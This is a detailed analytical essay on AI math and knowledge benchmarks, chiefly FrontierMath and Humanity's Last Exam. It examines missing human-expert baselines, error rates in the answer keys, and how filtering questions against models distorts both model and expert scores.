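| Reweighted score | | | 52% | 37% |

The average team's 30% fits several combinations, such as 2.8 problems from Tier 1, 1.1 from Tier 2 and 0.5 from Tier 3.

Every problem the model solved was also solved by at least one team, and on Tiers 2 and 3 it matched the eight teams' combined results. Oddly, it fell behind only on Tier 1, the supposedly easy tier, where it missed three of the four problems. Perhaps those problems required clever ideas more than knowledge, which would favor people with strong competition records. With only four problems, the result could also be chance.

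Epoch had measured o4-mini-medium at 19% on the full benchmark, but the reweighting predicts 37%. Since the method nearly doubles the model's score, it can't be trusted to get the human score right.

Epoch suspects that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers, which is plausible because it picked them to be accessible. The small number of problems is another likely cause. The reweighted score depends heavily on three Tier 2 problems. If the model had missed one of the two it solved, its score would have been 23%, close to the true 19%. The human scores depend on the same three problems.

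If the competition inflated human scores by the same proportion as the model's, the corrected human scores would be about 16% instead of 30% and about 27% instead of 52%. This estimate is rough. The true correction for people could be larger, because Epoch had matched the advanced problems to their fields, or smaller, because they were short of time.

Epoch nevertheless settled on 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark, though it wasn't sure the adjustment was "really any good". The range is best understood as a guess about teams that have suitable experts for the problems they face. In a footnote, Epoch said that AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge also counts.

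It also predicted that AI systems would clearly pass the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls between the low and high estimates of human performance, so it is unclear whether the model had overtaken people. Both estimates come from the same three Tier 2 problems.

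### Errors in 42% of the problems

At launch, Epoch had second reviewers check a random sample of problems, and about one in 20 needed a correction. Besiroglu and colleagues considered that rate comparable to other large benchmarks. There were early signs that this estimate was too optimistic. In the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a European AI Office employee who had won a silver medal at the IMO described taking five minutes to notice that the first public sample problem made no sense as written. It had been online for four months. The problem's author agreed that a formula was wrong and corrected it, but thought "nonsense" was too strong, since some models had apparently understood the intended question.

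In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a wrong problem statement. The grading program for the other had been rejecting correct answers. When Epoch regraded old attempts, five versions of OpenAI's models gained a point.

Epoch then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In May 2026, it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that humans were checking the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version of 12 June corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. These 147 problems were 42% of the benchmark's 350, about eight times the rate in the launch sample. The corrected benchmark has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

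The error rate in the answer key may be lower than 42%, because some corrections may have changed only a problem's wording. Still, the first reviewers missed many errors, probably because checking a FrontierMath answer properly means solving the problem again, which Epoch estimates takes an expert hours or days.

The MIT teams worked on the uncorrected problems. If those 23 were as faulty as the rest, about ten had errors. Fifteen of the 23 were not solved by any team, and the grader may not have accepted any correct answer to some of them. In the extreme case, all ten faulty problems are among those 15, which leaves 13 sound ones. The average team then scores 34%, the model 38% and the pooled teams 62%. The order stays the same, but the human scores rise by at least half. Epoch's page for the corrected benchmark doesn't include rescored competition results, so a model's score on the new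 version isn't comparable with the old human scores.

The errors also change how the earlier AI scores look, because some problems that seemed beyond AI in 2025 contained errors. According to *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its own work, AI models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. The review later left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, also 57%. The match is probably a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a badly worded question.

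### Right answers without the expected reasoning

Mathematicians spend much of their time proving things, but FrontierMath only checks the final answer. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who initiated a rival project, First Proof, criticized this kind of test in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). In his view, technology companies like results they can measure automatically, and they recast research questions into forms current systems can answer, which aren't necessarily the ones a research mathematician would work with.

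A solver can reach a large, unguessable number without proving anything. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of a certain kind exist for 1,000 objects. A program counts the arrangements for one to twelve objects, the counts appear to follow a formula, and the solver puts 1,000 into it. The problem passes the 1% rule because nobody could have guessed the answer blindly, but the solver has skipped the hard part, which was to prove that the formula always holds.

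*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues from experience with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run programs, but the essay's author couldn't get it to solve a single recent IMO problem. It also failed on a problem from a Hungarian school competition that four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved. The author had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. The model scored 28% on Tier 3, barely below its overall score, which also suggests that the tiers didn't track what was difficult for AI.

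Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, replied that the author hadn't used the set-up behind OpenAI's 32%, which was internal and allowed far longer reasoning. Epoch's own test of the public version gave 11%. Glazer had read the reasoning from the high-scoring run and said the model was pretty good at catching its own mistakes and backtracking. The author accepted the point about reasoning time but still didn't know what a score of 32% meant for mathematics with proofs. Another commenter, who had written FrontierMath problems, said that some problems' answers were much easier to guess than others.

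Epoch gave a fuller answer in June 2025. For *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025), 14 mathematicians read 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the records ended in the correct answer. Ho and colleagues call it "cheesing" when a model gets the answer without the intended reasoning. In one case, o3-mini found the right conjecture and used it to get the correct answer without trying to prove it. The mathematicians found cheesing in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, but they gave more than half of the correct solutions the top mark, meaning no cheesing at all.

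This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the scores are mostly guesswork, although it rests on 13 correct answers from runs that OpenAI carried out and shared. Ho and colleagues also concede that cheesing is a weakness of problems with numerical answers, and the mathematicians found the model knowledgeable but imprecise and short on creativity. One of them suspected that an olympiad problem for eighth-graders might be harder for AI than counting the points on a complicated curve. That would fit o4-mini's poor result on Tier 1 in the competition, though the mathematicians had reviewed a different model.

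The objection matters less for the comparison at MIT. The teams had laptops and could write programs, and they too earned points for answers alone. A team short of time had little reason to prove a formula that had worked in twelve cases. The answer format therefore makes both scores limited evidence about mathematical research, but it doesn't obviously favour the model over the teams. Epoch noted that it didn't yet know how the model had reached its answers.

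Later models have found other shortcuts. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work, according to Epoch, as quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). Epoch allows models to look up papers, and a mathematician would also have welcomed this shortcut.

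First Proof asks for proofs instead of numerical answers, and experts in each field grade them. Its ten problems come from research that mathematicians had finished but not yet published. In June 2026, none of the four systems entered, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, matched the standard of a top mathematician, according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Three months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of Tier 4, so AI systems were getting a fair number of research-level answers right but weren't yet writing proofs of that quality. OpenAI has since released a much stronger model.

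### Tier 4 without a human score

The best result on Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (13%) in October 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%) in January 2026 and received mostly favourable reviews from mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new model. That score is on the corrected version, which has 43 problems, two of them public. Solving 40 of the 41 private problems would give 97.6%.

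Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (Sina, 2026). Naskręcki had predicted a year earlier that this would take two to three years.

OpenAI's access to the problems can't explain much of the result. The company had seen 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, along with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% of those the company had seen, though Epoch didn't find the difference statistically significant. Astra solved 40 out of 41, so it missed at most one of the hidden problems that remained.

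No human score on Tier 4 appears to exist. The problems in the MIT competition all came from Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch's page for the corrected Tier 4 gives no human result, and Epoch's list of mathematical work, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no newer human baseline for any tier. Astra's score is so close to the maximum that people could do only slightly better, but how much worse they would do is unknown.

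Measuring a human expert score would be very expensive. If Naskręcki is right that a problem takes a mathematician at least a month, one attempt at each of the 43 problems would take more than three and a half years of specialists' working time. At two weeks per problem, it would still take over a year and a half. Each problem would also need a specialist in its area of mathematics.

Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions that mathematicians haven't answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organisation built one collection from problems that had resisted serious attempts, so that a solution by an AI would add to human knowledge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use 68 open questions from the list associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which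 a computer can check every step, so a formula that only seems to work earns no credit. The human score was zero when they chose the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two problems that no mathematician was known to have solved, though it's hard to say how many had seriously tried.

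## How Humanity's Last Exam was built and what its authors claim

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including astronomy, law and classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, released it in January 2025, partly because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them, but nobody recorded what specialists score on them.

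### A question's route into the exam

According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed explanation, and their name and institution. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, though the listed affiliations also include a beekeeping consultancy and a dance school. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

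Four AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered every question before any reviewer read it, and two more OpenAI models answered those without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if all the models got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for example by adding options.

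Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer. In most of the other 57,000 attempts, at least one model presumably answered correctly. If every attempt was a separate question, at least one model correctly answered around 80% of the questions contributors first proposed. The true figure is probably lower, because each rewording of a question may have counted as a new attempt. Even so, the models could apparently answer many of the questions that experts thought of, almost all of which the exam excludes.

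Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the 13,000 questions, choosing ones from their own fields. The reviewers came from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for hired experts, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They gave each question one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and suggestions for improving it. This left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers then chose the final questions with the help of the most thorough first-round reviewers, and kept some private to check whether models do better on questions that have been public for a while.

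The exam launched with 3,000 public questions. By April 2025, the organisers had removed questions in which readers had reported errors, as well as those that a model with web search could answer and a person could easily look up. They replaced some of these from a reserve pool and set the final total at 2,500.

### What the reviewers had to check

Under the first-round instructions, reviewers had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response to the question. They didn't have to check further if they lacked the background or would have needed more than five minutes to solve the question. For the hummingbird question, a reviewer with a doctorate in ecology could have looked up the muscle, or noted that the answer was a plausible small number and moved on. Reviewers who doubted an answer could mark the question "Unsure".

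The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. At four minutes each, reviewing all 13,000 questions once would take nearly 870 hours, which helps explain why they didn't ask reviewers for full solutions. Later audits found that the five-minute rule let some wrong answers through. The rule also means that a reviewer's approval is no evidence that the reviewer could have answered the question.

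The instructions said that questions should usually be at graduate level or above, but that an easier one could be acceptable if the models got it wrong. In the first round of review, a score of 3 meant that a question was challenging enough but that the knowledge it required was "not graduate-level nor complex". In the second round, questions good enough to include were described as usually having received a 3 in the first. Second-round reviewers could also give a low score to very basic questions that models happened to miss, so the organisers did try to keep out the easiest ones.

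The instructions also allowed trivia, chess problems, riddles and a handful of questions about films and television, as long as they were hard. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) calls the exam a "PhD-level benchmark" and cites as an example a question asking who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. A classicist might know the answer, but so might a keen reader of myths without a degree. Phan and colleagues don't say how many questions are like this. Many others plainly need years of study, but for some of the exam it isn't clear whose score would count as the expert score.

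### No score for experts

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam graded each question with the contributor's answer and explanation in front of them, so their reviews did not produce a human baseline. GPQA got its human baseline from the review step, because its expert validators had to answer each question themselves.

The organisers came closest to a human baseline when they had students from leading American universities solve samples of a few hundred questions in full to find mistakes. The published result describes the answer key, giving the rate at which experts disagreed with it after the authors had replied. Nobody reported how many questions the students got right on their own before the discussion began.

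### The claims about experts

The word "expert-level" became more prominent between the two versions of the paper. The 2025 abstract called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" ("closed-ended" means that each question has one definite answer). When the organisers and contributors published the work in *Nature* in 2026, they replaced "final" with "expert-level" in that sentence and titled the paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In the title, the word describes the questions, which is reasonable for most of them given who wrote and reviewed them.

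Both versions also claim that the models' low scores reveal a gap between AI and "the expert human frontier", and that the exam provides "a clear measurement of the gap" between AI and human expertise on questions of this kind. Measuring that gap requires scores for both the models and human experts, but the papers report only the models' scores.

The claim holds if the "frontier" means everything the contributors know between them. Their pooled score is 100%, apart from errors in the answer key, as it is for FrontierMath's authors, so OpenAI's o1, which scored 8.0%, was 92 points behind. But no individual expert is anywhere near that frontier. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the public questions, the second-highest number, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), but that is less than 3% of the exam.

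The authors write that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge", though earlier in the paper they say only that it would "suggest" this. They don't say how high the accuracy would have to be. A score close to 100% would support their claim whatever experts score, but a much lower one would have to be compared with an expert score.

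The authors caution that a high score wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or had reached artificial general intelligence, because the exam consists of structured problems and leans towards mathematics and science. They say that the low scores are "partially by design", since the selection process tries to remove questions that existing models can answer. They also warn that small changes near zero say little about progress. These cautions are sensible, but they don't cover the lack of a measured human expert score.

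Texas A&M University (2026) announced that the exam was so "deeply rooted in expert human knowledge that current AI systems consistently fail it". The filter explains more directly why the early models failed, since a question was removed if a model answered it correctly, according to the same press release as reprinted by SciTechDaily. The release also reports that newer models, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had reached roughly 40% to 50%, so current systems were not consistently failing.

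### How filtering can create a gap

Model filtering can make a model look far worse than experts who are no better than it. Suppose a model and a group of experts each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, with one expert answering each question. Suppose also that their successes are independent, so an expert is as likely to be right on a question the model gets wrong as on one it gets right.

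| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Model wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The test's makers now drop the 600 questions that the model got right. On the remaining 400, the model scores 0%, while the experts answer 240 correctly and still score 60%. The finished test shows a 60-point gap even though the model and the experts scored the same on the original questions.

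Independence is unrealistic, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose 500 of the questions are easier and 500 are harder, and the model and the experts each get 90% of the easier ones and 30% of the harder ones. Both still score 60% overall. The filtered test keeps the 50 easier and 350 harder questions that the model misses. The experts get 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350, or 37.5% of the total. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 37.5, although neither the model's nor the experts' ability has changed.

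If *m* is the share of the original questions that the model gets right, *e* the share that the experts get right and *b* the share that both get right, then the experts' score on the filtered test is

(*e* − *b*) / (1 − *m*).

| How the successes overlap | Both right, out of 1,000 | Model's score after filtering | Experts' score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap beyond chance | 360 | 0% | 60% |
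| Both find the same questions harder | 450 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Both get exactly the same questions right | 600 | 0% | 0% |

The model's score is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row describes a real test. To find out, someone would have to give the filtered questions to experts. Even then, the gap between the experts' score and the model's would partly reflect the filtering, so a fair comparison of their abilities would also need the rejected questions.

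The real exam differs from the example in ways that both lower and raise the experts' score. Several models filtered the questions, which removes more of those that are easy for everybody and makes the test harder for people too. Contributors also drew on their own experiments, including results that other specialists would struggle to find in print, and a colleague in the same field may do no better on those questions than a model. But some questions, such as those that depend on reading a diagram, may be hard for AI and routine for the right specialist.

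Filtering also affects the exam's other main result, that models are overconfident. The organisers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, and GPT-4o's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 89 percentage points on their measure. Suppose the model in the example gives every answer a confidence of 60%. This matches its accuracy over the original 1,000 questions, but it gets all of the 400 remaining questions wrong, so on those it appears overconfident by 60 points. How much of GPT-4o's 89-point gap came from filtering depends on its confidence and accuracy on the rejected questions.

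### Scores from launch to late 2026

The scores below come from the two versions of the paper, except for the last two rows, which come from Live Science and the Scale Labs leaderboard.

| Model | Maker | Helped filter the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | xAI | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 4.6% |
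| o1 | OpenAI | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No | 13.4% (text-only questions) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Google | No | 48.4% |
| Top of the leaderboard (autumn 2026) | | No | 54.8% |

The lowest scores are close to what blind guessing could achieve. If every multiple-choice question had five options, someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would get 4.8% of the exam right. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that. Such low scores would make sense if the organisers had removed most of the questions these models got right, including by luck. The filtering models still scored above zero because a model can answer the same question differently when asked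 again, and because the rules allowed a multiple-choice question to stay in if one model had answered it correctly.

Grok 2 wasn't used in the filtering, but it still scored only 3.0%. In the example with independent successes, a second model as good as the first would score 60% on the filtered test, the same as the experts. Grok 2's result suggests that the successes of different models in that generation overlapped heavily, so the filter removed most of the questions any of them could answer. The result is much weaker evidence about the overlap between models and people, who learn their subjects differently.

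Better knowledge and reasoning are the obvious candidates to explain most of the later rise to 54.8%. If models had scored higher mainly because the exam's makers hadn't filtered the questions against them, Grok 2 should have benefited too, and so should Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam and scored 7.8%. The top model answers about 1,370 of the 2,500 questions correctly, compared with 200 for o1, and many of the extra answers must involve serious mathematics and science, given what the exam contains.

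Scores may have risen partly because models have seen the questions, which have been public since January 2025. The *Nature* version lists later models separately for this reason. The private set is meant to detect this problem, but Scale Labs says it doesn't currently report results on that set. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much lower the scores would be on unseen questions.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Six weeks into 2026, the best score was 48.4%, so the forecast was slightly early. Live Science published that score alongside a figure of around 90% for human experts in their own fields, but neither version of the paper contains such a score.

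The exam's organisers also maintain an updated version called HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the private set, according to Scale Labs. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, this is another round of filtering questions against models, which would lower models' scores without adding any information about human performance. HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, came out the same month. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses it in place of the original exam, which it lists among its older tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, which isn't comparable with the 54.8% because the questions differ.

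How much of the original gap the models have closed depends on the missing expert score, much as it did when DeepMind compared Gopher with an estimate for MMLU. If *E* is the percentage that experts would get on the full exam, the share of o1's deficit that the best model has since made up is

(54.8 − 8.0) / (*E* − 8.0).

This is 65% if experts would score 80%, and 90% if they would score 60%. If they would score below 54.8%, the best model is already ahead of them.

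The claim in "Humanity's Last Exam" that specialists would beat the models on questions in their own fields was very likely right in January 2025, even for questions this narrow. The best full-exam score was o1's 8.0%, while GPQA's experts had scored 65% on hard questions of a different kind. Now that a model has scored 54.8%, it is no longer safe to assume that the experts are ahead.

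## What experts would score on Humanity's Last Exam

In February 2026, Live Science reported that human experts "score around 90% in their respective domains" on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best model had reached 48.4%. If experts do score 90%, they were still about 35 points ahead of the leaderboard's top score of 54.8% in autumn 2026. But the 90% figure is probably too high. Nobody appears to have measured it, and the exam's answer key has so many mistakes that even an expert who answered every question correctly would struggle to reach 90%.

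### Where the 90% might come from

The article doesn't identify a study, a group of experts or the number of people tested. A limited search found no measurement behind the figure and no other published expert score on the exam. Somebody may have run an unpublished test, but readers can't learn who took it, how long they had or which questions they saw.

The human score in the article may come from MMLU. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated expert accuracy on that test at 89.8%, and "Humanity's Last Exam" opens by noting that models had passed 90% on it. A journalist who wanted a human score to put next to 48.4% could have mistakenly used either number. This is only a guess, but the article also wrongly describes MMLU as mainly a test of coding and mathematics, which make up only a small part of its 57 subjects.

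### Human scores on the exam's questions

Novices have answered some of the exam's questions under controlled conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from eight tests to people with little or no experience of biological research. Some could use AI models, while others could use only the web. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the shorter questions. These included 18 from Humanity's Last Exam, with up to four hours for each.

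With AI help, the novices scored 27.8% on the exam's questions, which would match five correct answers out of 18. The AI models working alone averaged 10.7%, and the best scored 21.1%. Novices without AI scored lower, averaging about 5% across all eight tests, compared with just over 17% for those with AI.

Eighteen questions are too few to say much about the exam as a whole. A 95% interval around five out of 18 runs from about 12% to 51%, and with one fewer correct answer the assisted novices would have been almost level with the best model. A few participants also found questions from the exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to them early. The online copies could help explain why the assisted novices beat the best model here, although the best model did better on most of the other tests.

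The study had expert scores for four of its eight tests. Zhang and colleagues discuss three of these by name, all of them other biology tests, and their text includes no expert score for the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The first author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, helped organise the exam, so he would probably have known of a good expert score if there had been one.

On those three other tests, experts scored 22.2%, 31.0% and 32.5%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. The marking was strict. Experts had to identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, and any mistake lost the whole question, so scores on Humanity's Last Exam might be higher. But specialists can do badly on questions that other specialists have written for them, so it isn't safe to assume that an expert's score on any such test will be close to 90%.

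### What checks of the answer key found

Several groups have looked for mistakes in the exam's answer key. Their results put an upper limit on experts' scores but don't measure those scores.

The organisers ran two main rounds of checks before release, each on 300 questions. Reviewers from leading American research universities examined the answers, and each question's author could reply to objections. The first round revealed common weaknesses, such as answers that depended on how a number was rounded. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and drew a new sample. After the second round, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set's answers. A sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

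FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, reported a higher figure for chemistry and biology in July 2025. According to Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), its researchers checked 321 text-only questions using one of these tools and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed publications directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and calls these answers "incorrect or misleading".

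The organisers responded with another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. They noted that this would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count against an answer, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. Most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from how objections were counted.

Physicists at Durham University and elsewhere (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) found a similar share of bad answers while preparing *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of AI reasoning. They started with 228 questions in physics and related subjects, then removed those that had images, had multiple-choice answers or only tested recall. Of the 99 left, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

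Other questions had no single right answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depends on the maximum number of load cycles chosen. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard and gives a different result. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions planned for their main study because they were ambiguous or inconsistent, and corrected the answers to 14 of the remaining 79. By this count, 25 of the 90 questions, or 28%, had an official answer that was wrong or not the only right one. The questions were all multi-step problems, which may be more error-prone than the rest of the exam.

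*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest check, covered all 2,500 questions. The team worked at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists and AI models checked each question, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the uncertain questions may be good, because they come from engineering, the humanities and other subjects in which the team didn't attempt repairs.

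It would be a mistake to read the 1,143 revisions as 1,143 wrong answers. Some changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect anyone's score. Zhai and colleagues don't count the wrong answers separately, but their model results allow an estimate of how many questions had a change to the wording or the answer. They compared seven models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. If the questions that stayed the same contributed nothing to the improvement, then

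share of questions changed = gain on the whole test / gain on the changed questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 on the changed questions. The ratio of these gains implies that about 26% of the questions were changed. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that the team thought it could repair.

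An expert would lose marks because of some of those faults. One question described a patient with a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where in the brain the damage was. The answer key gave the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A neurologist who gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong on the original exam.

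Other corrections are more debatable. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. One question was about how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because hardware introduces small rounding differences. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is mathematically right, but an engineer who has watched these systems run might prefer the original.

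### Why the filter let wrong answers through

These error rates are much higher than the 6.49% of faulty questions found in MMLU. The rate was even higher in FrontierMath, where Epoch AI eventually changed or removed 42% of the problems. Difficult questions are harder to check, but the selection process for Humanity's Last Exam also favoured questions with wrong answers.

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that AI models failed. A model can fail a question because it is too hard, or because the model's answer is right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 50 of them, and the models give the right answer to 80% of the questions.

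| | Key is right | Key is wrong | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions proposed | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Removed because a model matches the key | 760 | 0 | |
| Questions left | 190 | 50 | 21% |

The filter removes most of the questions the contributors answered correctly and none of those they got wrong, so their 5% error rate rises to 21% among the questions that remain. In practice, a model would sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor, and reviewers would catch some of the errors, though the five-minute rule limited how many. Ríos also attributes the high error rate to how the organisers selected the questions.

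The model scores in *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation. If many of the miskeyed questions passed the filter because their keys were wrong, they would tend to be easier than the rest once corrected. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions, but only about 24% (calculated from its overall score and the 26% estimate) on the questions that hadn't needed a change.

Bias in the corrections could also explain the same numbers. The team used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest corrections, so the new answers may lean towards those that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen model gained no more than its competitors did, but these facts don't rule out bias. If it was common, *HLE-Verified* overstates both the number of errors and the models' real scores.

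Wrong answers in the key also make models look more overconfident than they are, as the filtering does. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had looked overconfident partly because some of its confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate or a score

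If experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, it does not follow that 15.4% of the answers are wrong or that experts would score 84.6%.

An expert who objects to an answer may be mistaken. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others might have rejected. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a reviewer can't easily look up. FutureHouse's comparison with published research has the same weakness, because a published paper can be out of date or wrong.

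Reviewers can also accept a wrong answer, especially if it comes with a convincing explanation, so the disagreement rate could be higher or lower than the true error rate. The disagreement rate also depends on the number of reviewers. If one objection counts as disagreement, and each of three reviewers independently objects to 5% of correct answers by mistake, a perfect answer key would have a disagreement rate of about 14%.

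An expert can score low on an exam and still agree with most of its answer key, because recognising a good answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a specialist answers 100 questions from her own field and matches the key on 50. She then reads the official explanations for the other 50, finds 35 convincing and rejects 15. She disagrees with the key on 15% of the questions, but her exam score is 50%. If she was wrong to reject four of the 15 and wrong to accept six of the 35, the key has at least 17 errors (11 she caught and six she missed).

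The organisers didn't publish how many questions their student auditors had solved correctly, and the physics study was another missed chance to measure a human score. Physicists read AI-written solutions to most of the 79 questions and looked for the first false step, but the study doesn't report what they would have answered themselves. The three models it used, all from 2026, reached the right answer in 65% of their attempts, measured against the corrected key. If they did equally well on the 14 miskeyed questions, they would have scored only about 53% against the original key.

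### The highest score the key allows

An expert who always gives the right answer loses marks only where the key is wrong. If the key error rate is *ε*, this perfect expert's score is about 1 − *ε*. For a less than perfect expert who is right on a share *a* of the soundly keyed questions and happens to match the key on a share *c* of the others, the expected score is

*a*(1 − *ε*) + *cε*.

The table below treats the audit results as error rates and assumes that experts never match a wrong key (*c* = 0). The results are approximate because the audits don't measure error rates exactly.

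| Source of the assumed error rate | Error rate | Perfect expert | Expert who is right on 80% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, whole exam | 15.4% | 84.6% | 67.7% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | 16.2% | 83.8% | 67.1% |
| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% | 65.6% |
| The same review, if one dissenter is enough | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | 29% | 71% | 56.8% |

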